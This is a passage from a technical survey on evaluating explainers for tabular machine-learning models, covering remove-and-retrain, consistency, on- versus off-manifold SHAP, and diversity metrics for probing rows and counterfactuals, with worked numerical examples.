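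The result still matters. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender discriminates against its applicants cares about how the model treats those applicants, and PGI and PGU would have been poor guides to that. The experiment is weaker evidence about AXE's general accuracy, because none of the false features predicted the model's outputs nearly as well as the protected one did, so the test had no feature like x3.

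### Removing features and retraining

Another way to avoid unfamiliar rows is to make them familiar by training a new model on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, called this remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It works as follows:

1. Explain every row in the training and test sets.
2. In each row, replace a given share of the top-ranked features with their mean.
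3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
5. Repeat for larger shares.

A steep fall in accuracy is a good result for the explainer, because it means the features it ranked highly carried information that the new model couldn't get from the remaining features.

Hooker and colleagues' main argument for retraining comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of the unaltered images correctly. After they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the network, not because they lacked information. Without retraining, a researcher would have attributed the fall to the loss of whichever pixels an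 explainer had ranked highest.

ROAR was also tested on a table with 16 features, only four of which were related to the label, using the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy soon fell as features were removed in that order, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 unrelated features were gone.

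In this second experiment, all 16 features shared a source of noise much larger than the signal. The best linear model gives some weight to the 12 features to subtract that noise from the other four. The original model therefore did use the 12, and the early fall in its accuracy partly reflected that use. A new model can cancel the noise using only the four. ROAR's result shows which features are needed to predict the label, and these can differ from the ones the original model used.

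Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one the explainer explained. They reply that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the removed features didn't matter or the remaining features carried the same information. If the information was redundant, accuracy should drop sharply once the last feature carrying it is removed, so they test removing several shares of the features.

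*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a small counterexample to the idea that a better ROAR score means a more informative explanation. Two features are independent coin tosses, and the label equals the first. The model is equally likely to treat either feature as important, and an explainer names the one it does. When the explainer names the second feature, ROAR removes it, and a new model can still predict the label from the first. A rule that always names the first feature contains no information about the model, but it gets a better ROAR score because ROAR then always removes the feature that equals the label.

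Song and colleagues found a similar effect in photographs. Blurring the explanations can't add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This bias doesn't carry over to tables, whose columns have no natural neighbours to blur, but the result still shows that a ROAR score can improve when the explanation has gained no information about the model.

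ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues, who include a version of it in XAI-Bench, point out that the explainer has to process the whole training set, and that a table with D features needs D + 1 altered datasets, with a separate model trained on each (24 models for 23 features). They also warn that retraining can give inaccurate results when features are highly correlated.

### Whether rows with the same explanation get the same prediction

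A test can also leave both the rows and the model as they are. Suppose two applicants receive identical explanations, but the model accepts one and refuses the other. Whatever separated them must be missing from the explanation. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turn this into a measure called consistency:

consistency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | x′ has the same explanation as x )

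Here f(x) is the predicted class, and x′ is a random row from the population of interest. The average over all rows is the explainer's overall consistency.

Their second measure, sufficiency, is different from the one in *ERASER*. It covers every row to which an explanation applies, even if the explainer gave that row a different explanation. This works best for rule-based explanations. One rule for the Adult census data applied to people with at most nine on a numerical education scale, no capital gains, and a value below a threshold in a third column. The test set had 1,690 such people, and the model made the same prediction for 1,655 of them, a sufficiency of 0.98. It is harder to say when an importance vector "applies" to another row, so Dasgupta and colleagues use only consistency for feature-importance explainers.

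They show that SHAP is perfectly consistent because its values add up to the output minus a constant, so two rows with the same values must have the same output. LIME and gradients don't have this guarantee. In the worked model, explanation A is the same for every row, so its consistency is the chance that two random rows get the same prediction, which is 0.70 if x1 and x2 follow bell curves. Explanation B's entries always add up to the log-odds plus 2, so its consistency is 1.

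An explainer can have perfect consistency without naming the right features. One that put the whole total on the unused x3, returning (0, 0, 4) for the worked row, would also have a consistency of 1. Consistency measures whether an explanation contains enough information to determine the prediction, but not whether it attributes the prediction to the features the model uses.

Consistency is also hard to estimate when explanations rarely repeat. SHAP's true consistency on Adult is 1, but the estimate was 0.02 because almost every person had a unique set of values and the estimate counts unique explanations as failures. Rounding the values raised the estimate to 0.11, and coarser rounding raised it to 0.95. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish an explainer with a consistency of 1 from one with a consistency of 0.5.

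*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about outside auditors who see only a model's decisions and the explanations for them. When there are many features, checking even basic consistency can take an enormous number of queries.

The best explainer can also change with the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided the Adult test set into two groups with different shares of high earners, the rule-based explainer Anchors was the most consistent in one group (0.934) and SHAP was in the other (0.885). They advise checking an explainer on the people it will be applied to.

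### A used feature and its copy

The hardest case for this view is a second row of the worked table, (2, 0, 2). Its log-odds are −2 + 4 + 0 = 2, so the model predicts the positive class with a probability of 0.881. This prediction depends on the high value of x1. One explanation attributes it to x1, and another attributes it to x3, a copy of x1 that the model ignores.

| Feature named | Neighbours with the same prediction | Fall in probability when the feature is set to 0 |
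| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | 98% | 0.762 |
| x3 | 98% | 0 |
| x2 | 16% | 0 |

AXE correctly gives a poor score to the explanation that names x2, but unlike a perturbation, it can't separate x1 from x3. The two columns contain the same numbers, so the same rows are closest to 2 in both. The area under the curve doesn't help, because the rankings x1, x2, x3 and x3, x2, x1 select identical neighbours for every n.

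ROAR has the same difficulty, because the retrained model can use either column in place of the other. Hooker and colleagues suggest masking, before retraining, any feature that the original model is known to ignore. That would work here, but it requires knowing that the model ignores x3. Without access to the formula, the obvious way to find out is to change x3 on its own, which creates a row that never occurs in real data.

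No better metric of this kind could solve the problem, because the formulas −2 + 2·x1 + x2 and −2 + x2 + 2·x3 give the same predictions for the whole table. Any score calculated only from the rows and the predictions must therefore be the same for both models, as the principle of on-manifold evaluation requires. Anyone who thinks the first model's explanation should name x1 and the second's x3 has to reject that principle, at least for tables with copied columns.

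### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues describe the choice as between explanations that are "true to the model" and those that are "true to the data". The first kind gives importance only to features the model uses in its calculation, while the second gives importance to any feature that carries the relevant information. For the row (2, 0, 2), interventional SHAP is true to the model and returns (4, 0, 0), while observational SHAP is true to the data and returns (2, 0, 2).

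Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the first approach with almost the same example. Their model outputs x1 and ignores x2, which always equals x1. They consider it plainly wrong that observational SHAP still gives x2 an importance of x1/2 − 1/4, which is never 0 because x1 is either 0 or 1.

Defenders of testing on altered rows also answer the complaint that some of those rows are impossible, by distinguishing a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into a program. Someone can enter two different weights for the same person, even though nobody can have both at once. The entered numbers cause the program's output, and the standard way to find the effect of one number is to change it while leaving the rest alone. This doesn't require any theory about how the characteristics affect one another in the real world.

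Frye and colleagues would reply that such a test shows how the formula is written, which may not affect how the model treats people. They trained one network to predict income from census data, and a second that made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. Ordinary SHAP gave sex an importance of zero in the second network, while on-manifold SHAP explained both networks similarly. If the two networks make nearly the same decisions about the same men and women, a report that only one of them depends on sex could mislead an auditor.

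Both kinds of explanation could be useful to this auditor. The on-manifold explanation shows that information about sex affects the predictions, and the ordinary one shows that the second network gets that information from other columns. Someone trying to fix the network would need to know both.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the choice with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, in rank order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with interventional rankings than with observational ones. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is the amount the output falls when that feature is set to its average.

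The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model tended to use one gene from each group of correlated genes and leave out the rest. Observational rankings recovered more of the 40 because they also gave credit to genes the model had left out. A researcher choosing genes for laboratory tests wants those rankings, even if they misdescribe the model. Switching to a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes also helped, and took seconds, whereas the observational calculation needed six hours of preparation.

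Frye and colleagues' results also support the connection between on-manifold importances and the data. They trained a model to predict LSD use from use of ten other drugs, then trained 1,024 more, one for each possible set of those drugs. The on-manifold importances for the original model agreed with the average gain in accuracy from adding each drug. They also show that, in the limit of a perfect model, on-manifold values describe how well each feature predicts the label. This is useful for studying the world but makes the values less useful for finding a fault in one particular model.

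Off-manifold rows can also occur in practice. If a clerk mistypes x3 in the row (2, 0, 2) as 0, the original model still gives a probability of 0.881, but the model that uses x3 gives 0.119. The applicant could not have learned of this difference from the original table. The same can happen when a lender starts to serve a new group of customers, or when people learn to change one column without changing the others. Perturbation tests are more relevant in these situations if the perturbations resemble the expected errors or changes.

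*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes ManifoldShap, a compromise that intervenes on features but runs the model only on realistic rows. The paper argues that ordinary interventional values can change when only the model's off-manifold behaviour changes, and that observational values are sensitive to the feature distribution and give credit for mere correlation. But when x1 and x3 are exact copies, this kind of compromise can't identify which one the model uses, because every row where they differ is off the manifold.

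In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still treated the matter as a modelling choice that researchers should report. The two approaches give the same importances when the features are independent, so Chen and colleagues hope to avoid the choice by rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors. In the worked table, that would mean treating x1 and x3 as one factor. Both versions of SHAP would then give that factor an importance of 4 for the row (2, 0, 2), but the explanation would no longer show which of the two columns the model uses.

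## Diversity of the samples behind or inside an explanation

LIME and Kernel SHAP fit their surrogates to rows they generate, and different rows can produce a different importance vector. Some researchers therefore also judge an explainer by the diversity of the rows it generates.

Sample diversity can refer to the probing rows that an explainer generates to query the model, which the user never sees, or to the example rows it returns as the explanation. Returned rows may be prototypes, which are typical rows with a given prediction, or counterfactuals, which are altered rows that get a different prediction. For someone who was refused a loan, a counterfactual might be the same application for a smaller loan. The importances may be wrong if the probing rows are too similar. Returned rows that are too similar give the user the same advice several times, even if each one is correct.

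### Why LIME needs rows that are both varied and close

LIME estimates a feature's effect by comparing the model's outputs on rows in which that feature differs, so it cannot estimate the effect of a feature that never changes. If the model returns only a class and every probing row gets the same class, the surrogate fits a constant and gives every feature an importance of 0.

Rows that vary too much can hide effects specific to the case being explained. Suppose income affects everyone's loan decision, but length of employment matters only for applicants under 25. To explain a decision about a 22-year-old, LIME needs rows that resemble young applicants. In a sample drawn from applicants of all ages, the effect of employment mostly disappears, and the explanation describes how the model treats applicants in general.

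Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that standard LIME has this second problem. For tables, LIME draws its rows from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, whichever row it is explaining. Only the weights make the result local, and the default weights fall slowly with distance. A row that differs from the original by 0.75 standard deviations in every column still gets 37% of the full weight. On synthetic data shaped like two interlocking half-moons, LIME drew boundaries with similar slopes for three rows in different places, although the model's real boundary ran in a different direction near each one.

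### Two entropy scores for probing rows

Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, name three properties that probing rows should have. They should resemble real data, stay near the original and be diverse. POMELO itself is a version of LIME that uses generative networks to produce the rows. It measures diversity with two kinds of entropy:

class-label entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

output entropy = −∫₀¹ q(s) ln q(s) ds

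Here p(c) is the share of probing rows that the model assigns to class c, and q(s) is the density of the model's output for the class being explained. In both cases a higher score means more diversity.

With two classes, class-label entropy ranges from 0, when every row gets the same class, to 0.693 nats, when the classes are equally common. If 196 of 200 rows get one class and 4 get the other, the entropy is −0.98 × ln 0.98 − 0.02 × ln 0.02 = 0.098 nats. A surrogate fitted to those classes would depend heavily on the four rows in the smaller class.

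The easiest way to raise the score is to sample farther away. The next table shows what happens when a sampler adds independent normal noise to each feature of the worked row, (0.5, 3, 0.5). The counts are expected numbers out of 200.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Rows in the negative class | Class-label entropy | Average distance from the worked row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
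| 0.44 | 4 | 0.098 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 37 | 0.479 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 77 | 0.666 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 93 | 0.691 | 16.0 |

The last sampler has a nearly perfect entropy score, but its rows typically lie 10 standard deviations away in each column, where the table has no data. An entropy score is therefore not very informative without the distance.

Output entropy is used because LIME usually fits its surrogate to probabilities instead of classes. Ademi and colleagues estimate it by sorting the outputs into 20 bins. Its maximum is 0, when the outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it falls to about −3.0 when they are all in one bin.

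Neither class-label entropy nor output entropy accounts for how far apart the outputs are. Suppose half of one sample's outputs are 0.53 and half are 0.93, while half of another's are 0.48 and half are 0.52. The gap between the two values is ten times as wide in the first sample, but class-label entropy is higher for the second (0.693 versus 0) because only its outputs fall on both sides of 0.5. Output entropy is −2.3 for both because each sample's outputs are split equally between two bins.

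Ademi and colleagues tested POMELO only on images. They explained a classifier that sorted celebrity photographs into five hair categories, using 800 altered versions of each photograph. Versions made by a diffusion model had the highest diversity score, 1.48 (five equally common classes would score 1.61 in nats). LIME's common method of blacking out parts of the picture scored poorly on both diversity and closeness. It also pushed the predictions towards black hair, so the sample reflected the black patches more than the person in the photograph.

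The experiment doesn't show that more diverse samples made the explanations more faithful. POMELO's explanations overlapped better with the regions people marked as hair, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. In tests that replaced pixels in order of importance, each sampler tended to do best when the test used its own kind of replacement. Ademi and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from those scores and call for different metrics. They had also chosen the samplers' settings by judging the closeness and diversity of the altered photographs by eye, so the diversity scores partly reflect that tuning.

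### Changing how LIME samples tables

Laugel and colleagues (2018) proposed Local Surrogate, a method for getting both classes without sampling far from the original row. It searches outwards from that row until the predicted class changes, then samples evenly in a small sphere around the point where it changes. For the worked row, the nearest point on the boundary is (−0.3, 2.6, 0.5), which is 0.9 away. Sampling evenly around it gives equal numbers of each class however small the sphere is, so class-label entropy is at its maximum.

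They tested the method on random forests trained on four public tables and the half-moons. To score a surrogate, they drew new rows close to the row being explained and measured the surrogate's AUC in predicting the forest's classes for them. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME with a narrower kernel | Local Surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
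| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the public tables, narrowing the kernel helped much less than moving the sample did. This is good evidence that the choice of rows affects how well a surrogate imitates a model near a given row. But Local Surrogate describes the nearest boundary, which suits someone asking why an application fell on the wrong side of it. It is less suited to explaining why a probability is 0.95 instead of 0.90 when the boundary is far away.

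A well-fitting surrogate can also give a bad explanation. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez used LIME to explain a decision tree that identified the copyists of a medieval Bible from features such as margins and line spacing. When they replaced three randomly chosen features with an impossible value, the surrogate's R² rose from 0.13 to 0.39. But the explanation got worse, because one of the corrupted features was important to the prediction and LIME assigned evidence to the wrong side.

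Another approach is to learn to generate realistic rows. Lahiri and Edakunni (2020), in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, took the 20 training rows nearest to the row being explained and trained CTGAN, a generative network for tables, to produce 500 similar ones. They scored the resulting explanations by their recall of the features on a decision tree's path. Their method scored 0.75 on breast cancer data and 0.82 on heart disease data, against LIME's 0.72 and 0.81. It did much worse on the Pima diabetes data, scoring 0.82 against LIME's 0.98. They also replaced LIME's linear surrogate with a small tree of linear models, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of sampling.

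In a second experiment, Lahiri and Edakunni tested each surrogate on the other method's rows. On the breast cancer data, their surrogate matched the model on 99% of its own rows but only 62% of LIME's. LIME's surrogate matched it on 93% of its own rows and 91% of theirs. They take this as a sign that LIME's rows are noisy. It could equally mean that a sample based on 20 neighbours covers too little of the model's behaviour to be useful even slightly beyond those neighbours.

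Knab and colleagues list many other sampling variants for tables. GuidedLIME picks rows that cover as much as possible with little repetition, which comes close to optimising diversity directly. US-LIME keeps the rows near a decision boundary. It is hard to say which variant works best, because half of those in the survey have no public code and many papers compare their method only with standard LIME.

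### Measuring the rows that users see

Diversity has a more obvious use when the rows are themselves the explanation. *MCCE* (Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 22-year-old who is refused a loan of $5,951 over 48 months. One counterfactual reduces the loan to $4,000, and another keeps the amount but shortens the term to 12 months. A pair suggesting loans of $4,000 and $3,990 would be much less helpful.

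The simplest measure for N returned rows is the mean pairwise distance:

2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ d(eᵢ, eⱼ), over all pairs with i < j

Redelmeier and colleagues describe diversity in this way, although their printed formula is a sum that isn't divided by the number of pairs. For the distance d, they suggest Gower's distance, which handles tables with mixed column types. It divides each numerical difference by the column's range, counts a difference in category as 1, and averages over the columns. A change of occupation therefore counts as much as a move from the lowest income in the data to the highest.

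Some methods instead count the features in which two rows differ, ignoring the size of the differences. The counterfactual library DiCE uses a determinant:

det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

Each entry of the matrix K measures how similar two counterfactuals are, with 1 meaning they are identical. For two counterfactuals separated by a distance d, the determinant of K is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. In larger sets, a single pair of duplicates makes the determinant 0.

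Here are three sets of counterfactuals for the worked row. The model puts every counterfactual in the negative class. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences.

| Set | Counterfactuals | Mean distance | Mean number of differing features | Determinant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repetitive | (−1, 3, 0.5), (−1.1, 3, 0.5), (−1.2, 3, 0.5) | 0.13 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Varied | (−1, 3, 0.5), (0.5, 0, 0.5), (−1, 0, 0.5) | 3 | 1.33 | 0.78 |
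| Padded | (−1, 3, 0.5), (−1, 3, 5), (−1, 3, −5) | 6.67 | 1 | 0.94 |

The varied set is the most useful, because it shows that lowering either x1 or x2 is enough. The padded set gives the same advice about x1 three times and adds changes to x3, which the model doesn't use, yet it scores highest on mean distance and on the determinant. Only the count of differing features ranks the varied set first, and that count gives the other two sets the same score.

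Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez use yet another formula, which sums the distances over all ordered pairs of examples and divides by 2N:

diversity = Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (2N), over all i ≠ j

This score equals the mean pairwise distance multiplied by (N − 1)/2, so it grows with the number of examples even if they are no more varied. Adding a near-copy of each row to the varied set raises the score from 3 to about 6, while the mean distance falls to 2.4 and the determinant to nearly 0, which makes more sense. The score is safe only for comparing sets of the same size.

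They pair it with a measure called non-representativeness:

non-representativeness = Σ ℓ(y*, f(x)) / N

The sum runs over the examples, y* is the prediction to be explained, and ℓ is a loss. A low score means the model gives the examples the prediction they are supposed to illustrate. For counterfactuals, y* must be the desired prediction instead, since otherwise a perfect set would get a high score.

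Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez used both measures to compare three ways of choosing prototypes for a neural network that recognised rotated handwritten digits. Each method picked six images per digit.

| Method | Diversity (high is good) | Non-representativeness (low is good) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K-medoids | 8.81 | 0.04 |
| MMD | 9.59 | 0.30 |
| ProtoDash | 11.01 | 0.70 |

The three methods rank in opposite orders on the two measures. K-medoids' examples of the digit 4 all had thin strokes and an open top, so a reader might conclude that the network requires an open top. MMD's examples included a 4 with a closed top. From ProtoDash's examples, a reader could see that the network might confuse 4 with 5 and 7 with 2, which would be useful to someone trying to fix it. The opposite rankings are an early sign of a trade-off between faithfulness and diversity, but they come from three methods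 on one set of images.

In *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations*, Vo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out that a counterfactual should change few features, which leaves less room for the counterfactuals in a set to differ. They also warn that diverse counterfactuals reveal more of the model's decision boundary and could help someone identify people in the data.

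Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed more than 30 methods for producing several counterfactuals. The usual argument for diversity is that nobody knows in advance which changes a particular person can make, so a varied set is more likely to contain one that suits them. They accept this argument for sets that propose different actions. They are more doubtful about sets whose feature values merely differ, which are the most common kind, and see them as mainly useful for debugging models. They add that many methods start to produce repetitive counterfactuals when users ask for more.

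### Turning counterfactuals into importances

A set of counterfactuals can also produce an importance vector. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) scores each feature by the share of counterfactuals that change it, averaged over sets of different sizes. The reasoning is that a feature must matter to a prediction if changing the prediction often requires changing the feature.

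These importances measure something different from LIME's or SHAP's. Mothilal and colleagues describe a model that predicts the positive class when 0.45·x1 + 0.1·x2 is at least 0.5. For a row where both features equal 1, LIME and SHAP give x1 much more importance because its coefficient is larger. But lowering either x1 to 0.88 or x2 to 0.49 changes the prediction, so a set with one counterfactual for each change would give the two features equal importance.

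The diversity of the counterfactuals affects the importances. In the varied set above, x1 and x2 each change in two of the three counterfactuals, so the importances are (0.67, 0.67, 0). The padded set gives (1, 0, 0.67), which assigns importance to the unused x3 and none to x2. DiCE discourages padded sets by also penalising distance from the original row, but a stronger preference for diversity counteracts that penalty.

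Something similar may have happened on the German Credit data, which has 20 features. For 98% of the applicants tested, DiCE's top two features were the ones that LIME ranked 13th and 18th. DiCE also tended to agree less with the other explainers as the number of counterfactuals grew, and the correlation sometimes became negative. Importances from an older counterfactual method with no diversity term agreed better with LIME and SHAP. This shows that a diversity term changes the importances, though it doesn't show which importances are right.

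### Necessity and sufficiency

Mothilal and colleagues also use counterfactuals to test other explainers' importances. They ask a generator for a fixed number of counterfactuals per row and count how many distinct, successful ones it finds:

- The necessity of a feature is the success rate when only that feature may change.
- The sufficiency of a feature is the success rate when everything may change, minus the success rate when that feature must stay fixed.

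This is a third meaning of "sufficiency", different from both *ERASER*'s and that of Dasgupta and colleagues.

They applied these tests to the top three features from LIME and SHAP for 200 rows from each of three income and credit datasets. On German Credit, no top feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three together almost always changed the prediction. Sufficiency was close to 0 on both German Credit and the Adult census data. Mothilal and colleagues conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient.

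The worked model suggests a less worrying interpretation. Lowering either x1 or x2 alone can change the prediction, so each has a necessity of 1, while x3 has 0. These scores correctly expose explanation C. But fixing any one feature leaves x1 or x2 free to change the prediction, so all three have a sufficiency of 0. A low sufficiency score means only that the prediction can be changed another way, and a model with 20 features usually has several. Comparing one top feature with the 17 features outside the top three is also lopsided.

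The scores also depend on how the counterfactuals are generated. A yes/no feature has only one other value, so changing it alone can produce only one counterfactual. If the test requires eight, the feature's necessity score can't exceed 0.125, however much the model relies on it. On a set of LendingClub loans, the older generator often failed to find several distinct counterfactuals with the top feature fixed. These failures raised that feature's sufficiency score, even though they were partly due to a weak search.

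The necessity scores broadly followed LIME's and SHAP's rankings. The main exception was the feature LIME ranked second on the Adult data, which was usually education.

### CID and its faithfulness scores

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, make use of failed counterfactuals as well. For each row, they use DiCE to generate 50 altered rows that change the prediction and 50 that don't. They then estimate how each feature's values are distributed in the two groups, and define its importance as

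1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

where p and q are the two densities. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If low glucose appears mainly in the rows that change a diabetes prediction, glucose gets a high importance. An unused feature should score near 0, but random differences between two groups of 50 will keep it above that.

Conti and colleagues compared CID with other explainers on comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the usual sense, replacing features with their means and averaging over the whole ranking. These are the results for a logistic regression on the diabetes data, along with two variations on CID that they tried in an appendix:

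| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CID | 0.541 | −0.129 |
| CID with a different smoothing kernel (Epanechnikov) | 0.159 | 0.000 |
| CID with a genetic search for counterfactuals | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| SHAP | 0.130 | 0.375 |
| LIME | 0.128 | 0.370 |
| DiCE | 0.049 | 0.394 |

Conti and colleagues conclude that CID is generally more faithful than the other methods, but there are reasons for caution. CID's large lead on comprehensiveness disappears when the smoothing kernel or the search method changes, although its lead on sufficiency remains. The margins of error for comprehensiveness are also wide, at ±0.26 for CID and ±0.14 for SHAP.

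SHAP's low scores are also odd. A logistic regression adds up its features' contributions, so replacing features with their means in order of signed contribution, largest first, lowers the model's output as much as possible at every step. SHAP values measured from those means would give that order, and no explainer could beat it on either metric. CID's win suggests that the comparison ranked SHAP values by absolute size or measured them from a different baseline.

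CID also shared only 46% to 57% of its top four features with the other explainers. Conti and colleagues take this to mean that CID gives a complementary view of the model. But the diabetes data has eight features, so two random sets of four features would share 50% on average.

For a random forest on a heart disease dataset, CID and LIME had nearly equal comprehensiveness scores (1.80 and 1.82), both higher than SHAP's 1.37. An average difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so these scores must be on some other scale, and only their order is informative.

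### Whether diversity is evidence of quality

The argument for diversity is that an explainer can't reveal behaviour its rows never triggered, just as K-medoids' examples didn't show that the network accepts a 4 with a closed top. A varied set of counterfactuals also shows that a prediction can change in more than one way. Laugel and colleagues' 2023 review cites an experiment in which people who saw several explanations understood a classifier better and were more satisfied.

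Rows can score high on diversity and still be useless. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10 got almost the highest possible entropy in the worked example, and the padded set of counterfactuals got the best determinant by changing a feature that the model ignores.

An explanation can also be perfect when the score is low. With noise of 0.1, every probing row around the worked row gets the same class, so class-label entropy is 0. LIME can still recover the coefficients (2, 1, 0) exactly from the log-odds of those rows, because the log-odds vary even though the class doesn't. If the model returned only classes, LIME couldn't recover the coefficients from this sample.

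Diversity seems most useful as a warning. If the surrogate is fitted to classes and 196 of 200 probing rows get the same class, something is probably wrong. A diversity score is more meaningful for comparing explainers when their samples are about equally close to the original row and, for counterfactuals, change the prediction about equally often.

The experiments so far don't establish that raising diversity makes feature importances more faithful. Local Surrogate changed where the sample was drawn, Lahiri and Edakunni changed both the surrogate and the rows, and POMELO made its samples both more realistic and more varied. A direct test would change only the variety of the rows and keep the explainer, the distance and the realism fixed.

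### Which explainers a diversity metric can score

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that no single set of metrics can apply to every explainer, because explainers produce different kinds of output, such as lists of examples and lists of feature importances. Sample diversity, for example, does not apply to explainers that have no sample.

| Explainer | Rows it generates or returns | Applicable measures |
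| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME, SmoothGrad | Random variations of the original row | Class-label and output entropy |
| Kernel SHAP | Rows with sets of features replaced | Both entropies, with caution |
| Integrated gradients | Points on a line from the baseline to the row | Both entropies, but they mean little |
| Gradients, gradient × input | None besides the original row | None |
| K-medoids, MMD, ProtoDash | Prototypes | Pairwise distance and non-representativeness |
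| DiCE | Counterfactuals | Pairwise distance, differing features and determinant |
| CID | Successful and failed counterfactuals | The same as for DiCE, within each group |

Kernel SHAP's formula specifies how much weight each set of features gets. A version that favoured more varied rows without correcting for those weights would no longer estimate Shapley values.

Class-label entropy can be computed for integrated gradients, but it is irrelevant there. On the worked row, the line from the all-zero baseline crosses the decision boundary exactly halfway, so half of its points are in each class and the entropy is 0.693, the maximum, even though all the points lie in a single direction. CID would get the same entropy for any row and any two-class model, because it always collects 50 rows that change the prediction and 50 that don't.

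A benchmark should leave the diversity column blank for Gradients, which computes the slope directly from the model and needs no sample. Entering 0 would penalise the explainer for not using one.

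## Diversity of explanations across a dataset

An explainer that runs on every row of a table returns one importance vector per row. These vectors may be nearly identical or all different, regardless of how diverse the rows the explainer generated to compute them were. If a bank's explainer gives "high existing debt" as the main reason for every refusal, the model may treat all applicants alike, or the explainer may be missing differences between them.

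In the worked model, constant and varied explanations can both be accurate because they define "importance" differently. Explanation A gives the coefficients, which are (2, 1, 0) for every row. Explanation B gives the contributions, which are (1, 3, 0) for the row (0.5, 3, 0.5) and (4, 0, 0) for the row (2, 0, 2).

Some researchers treat variety among explanations as a good sign, because it suggests that an explainer is describing individual predictions. Others treat it as complexity that an explainer should avoid unless it makes the explanations more faithful.

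### Variety as a sign of local explanations

*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) includes a strict version of the first view, an axiom called separability, which requires different rows to have different explanations. A violates this axiom for every pair of rows. The axiom seems too strict, though, because two applicants who differ only in a column that the model ignores should get the same explanation.

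Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, measure variety on a scale instead. Their explainer, developed at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, assigns importance to concepts such as "suspicious device" instead of raw columns. A concept's importance is the change in the predicted probability of fraud when the explainer sets that concept to present or absent. Their diversity measure is

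diversity = 1/(KM) × Σₖ Σᵢ (φₖᵢ − mean of φₖ)²

where φₖᵢ is the importance of concept k for row i, K is the number of concepts and M is the number of rows. This is the variance of each concept's importance across the rows, averaged over the concepts, and it works equally well for features. On the two worked rows, A scores 0. B's entries differ from their means by 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so B scores (2.25 + 2.25 + 0)/3 = 1.5.

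Moreira and colleagues applied the measure to a neural network that scored an online retailer's transactions for fraud. Two of their explainers reproduced the network's scores with an average error below 10 percentage points, but one had a diversity of 0.04 and the other 0.23. The less diverse explainer gave each concept nearly the same importance for every transaction. Moreira and colleagues conclude that researchers need to measure diversity to find out how local an explainer is.

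They also compared versions of the explainer with fixed and variable weights on 107,000 test transactions:

| Weights linking the concepts | Agreement with the network's scores | Diversity, concepts set to absent | Diversity, concepts set to present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same for every transaction | 96.6% | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Different for each transaction | 99.3% | 0.087 | 0.331 |

The more varied version agrees better with the network, but it also receives the network's score as an input, and Moreira and colleagues attribute the improvement to that input. The comparison therefore doesn't show that variety made the explanations more accurate. As with B, the version with fixed weights has some diversity because the effect of a fixed weight still depends on the row.

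A related property, distinguishability, comes from work on explainers that return training examples. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, found that several such explainers kept returning the same few ambiguous photographs, whichever prediction they were explaining. One of the paper's measures, explanation overlap, is the number of examples that two random explanations share, divided by the number that appear in either. Low overlap means the explanations are easy to tell apart.

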